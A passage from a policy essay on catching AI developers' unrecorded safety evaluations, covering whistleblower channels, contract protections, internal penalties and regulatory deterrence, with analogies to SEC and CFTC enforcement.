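Reconciliation can't find a test that left no logs, and administrators may be able to alter the logs that exist. A colleague who knows about the test may then be the only source of information. Financial regulators rely heavily on such people. The SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2024 and awarded whistleblowers $255 million (SEC, 2024). Two people submitted over 14,000 of those tips, so any reporting channel needs staff who can pick out the useful reports.

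A reporting channel also fails if companies can deter people from using it. The SEC fined J.P. Morgan $18 million in the same year under a rule against impeding whistleblowers. An AI company should state in its employment and contractor agreements that people may report missing evaluation records to the auditor or a regulator despite any confidentiality clause. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, but a missing record might not count as either.

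An employee can report a suspicious job more safely by giving the auditor its job ID than by copying a transcript that may contain working attack instructions or trade secrets. The auditor can then look for the job in the scheduler's logs and the signed history.

Penalties should start inside the company. Unrecorded gating evaluations should follow the same rule as exploratory scores, which can count against a release but never in its favor. Otherwise, people could easily hide bad results by not recording them. Managers should face consequences for untracked runs that they ordered or ignored, since the bank cases show how quickly a rule stops working when supervisors break it.

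People who promptly report their own mistakes should get much lighter treatment. In the January 2025 settlements, one firm that reported itself to the SEC paid $600,000, while the others generally paid between $4 million and $12 million, according to BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues* (2025). People who conceal their mistakes during an investigation should get much harsher treatment. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, sued one trader in 2021, alleging that he made false or misleading statements about deleting messages it had asked to have preserved.

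Fines from a regulator may be too small to deter a large developer. If an unrecorded evaluation violated New York's amended RAISE Act and had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $100,000, far less than the cost of delaying a major model. Reconciliation would raise the chance of detection. A regulator with the necessary power could also make the company repeat the evaluation in front of an outside observer and suspend the release until the repeat is finished.
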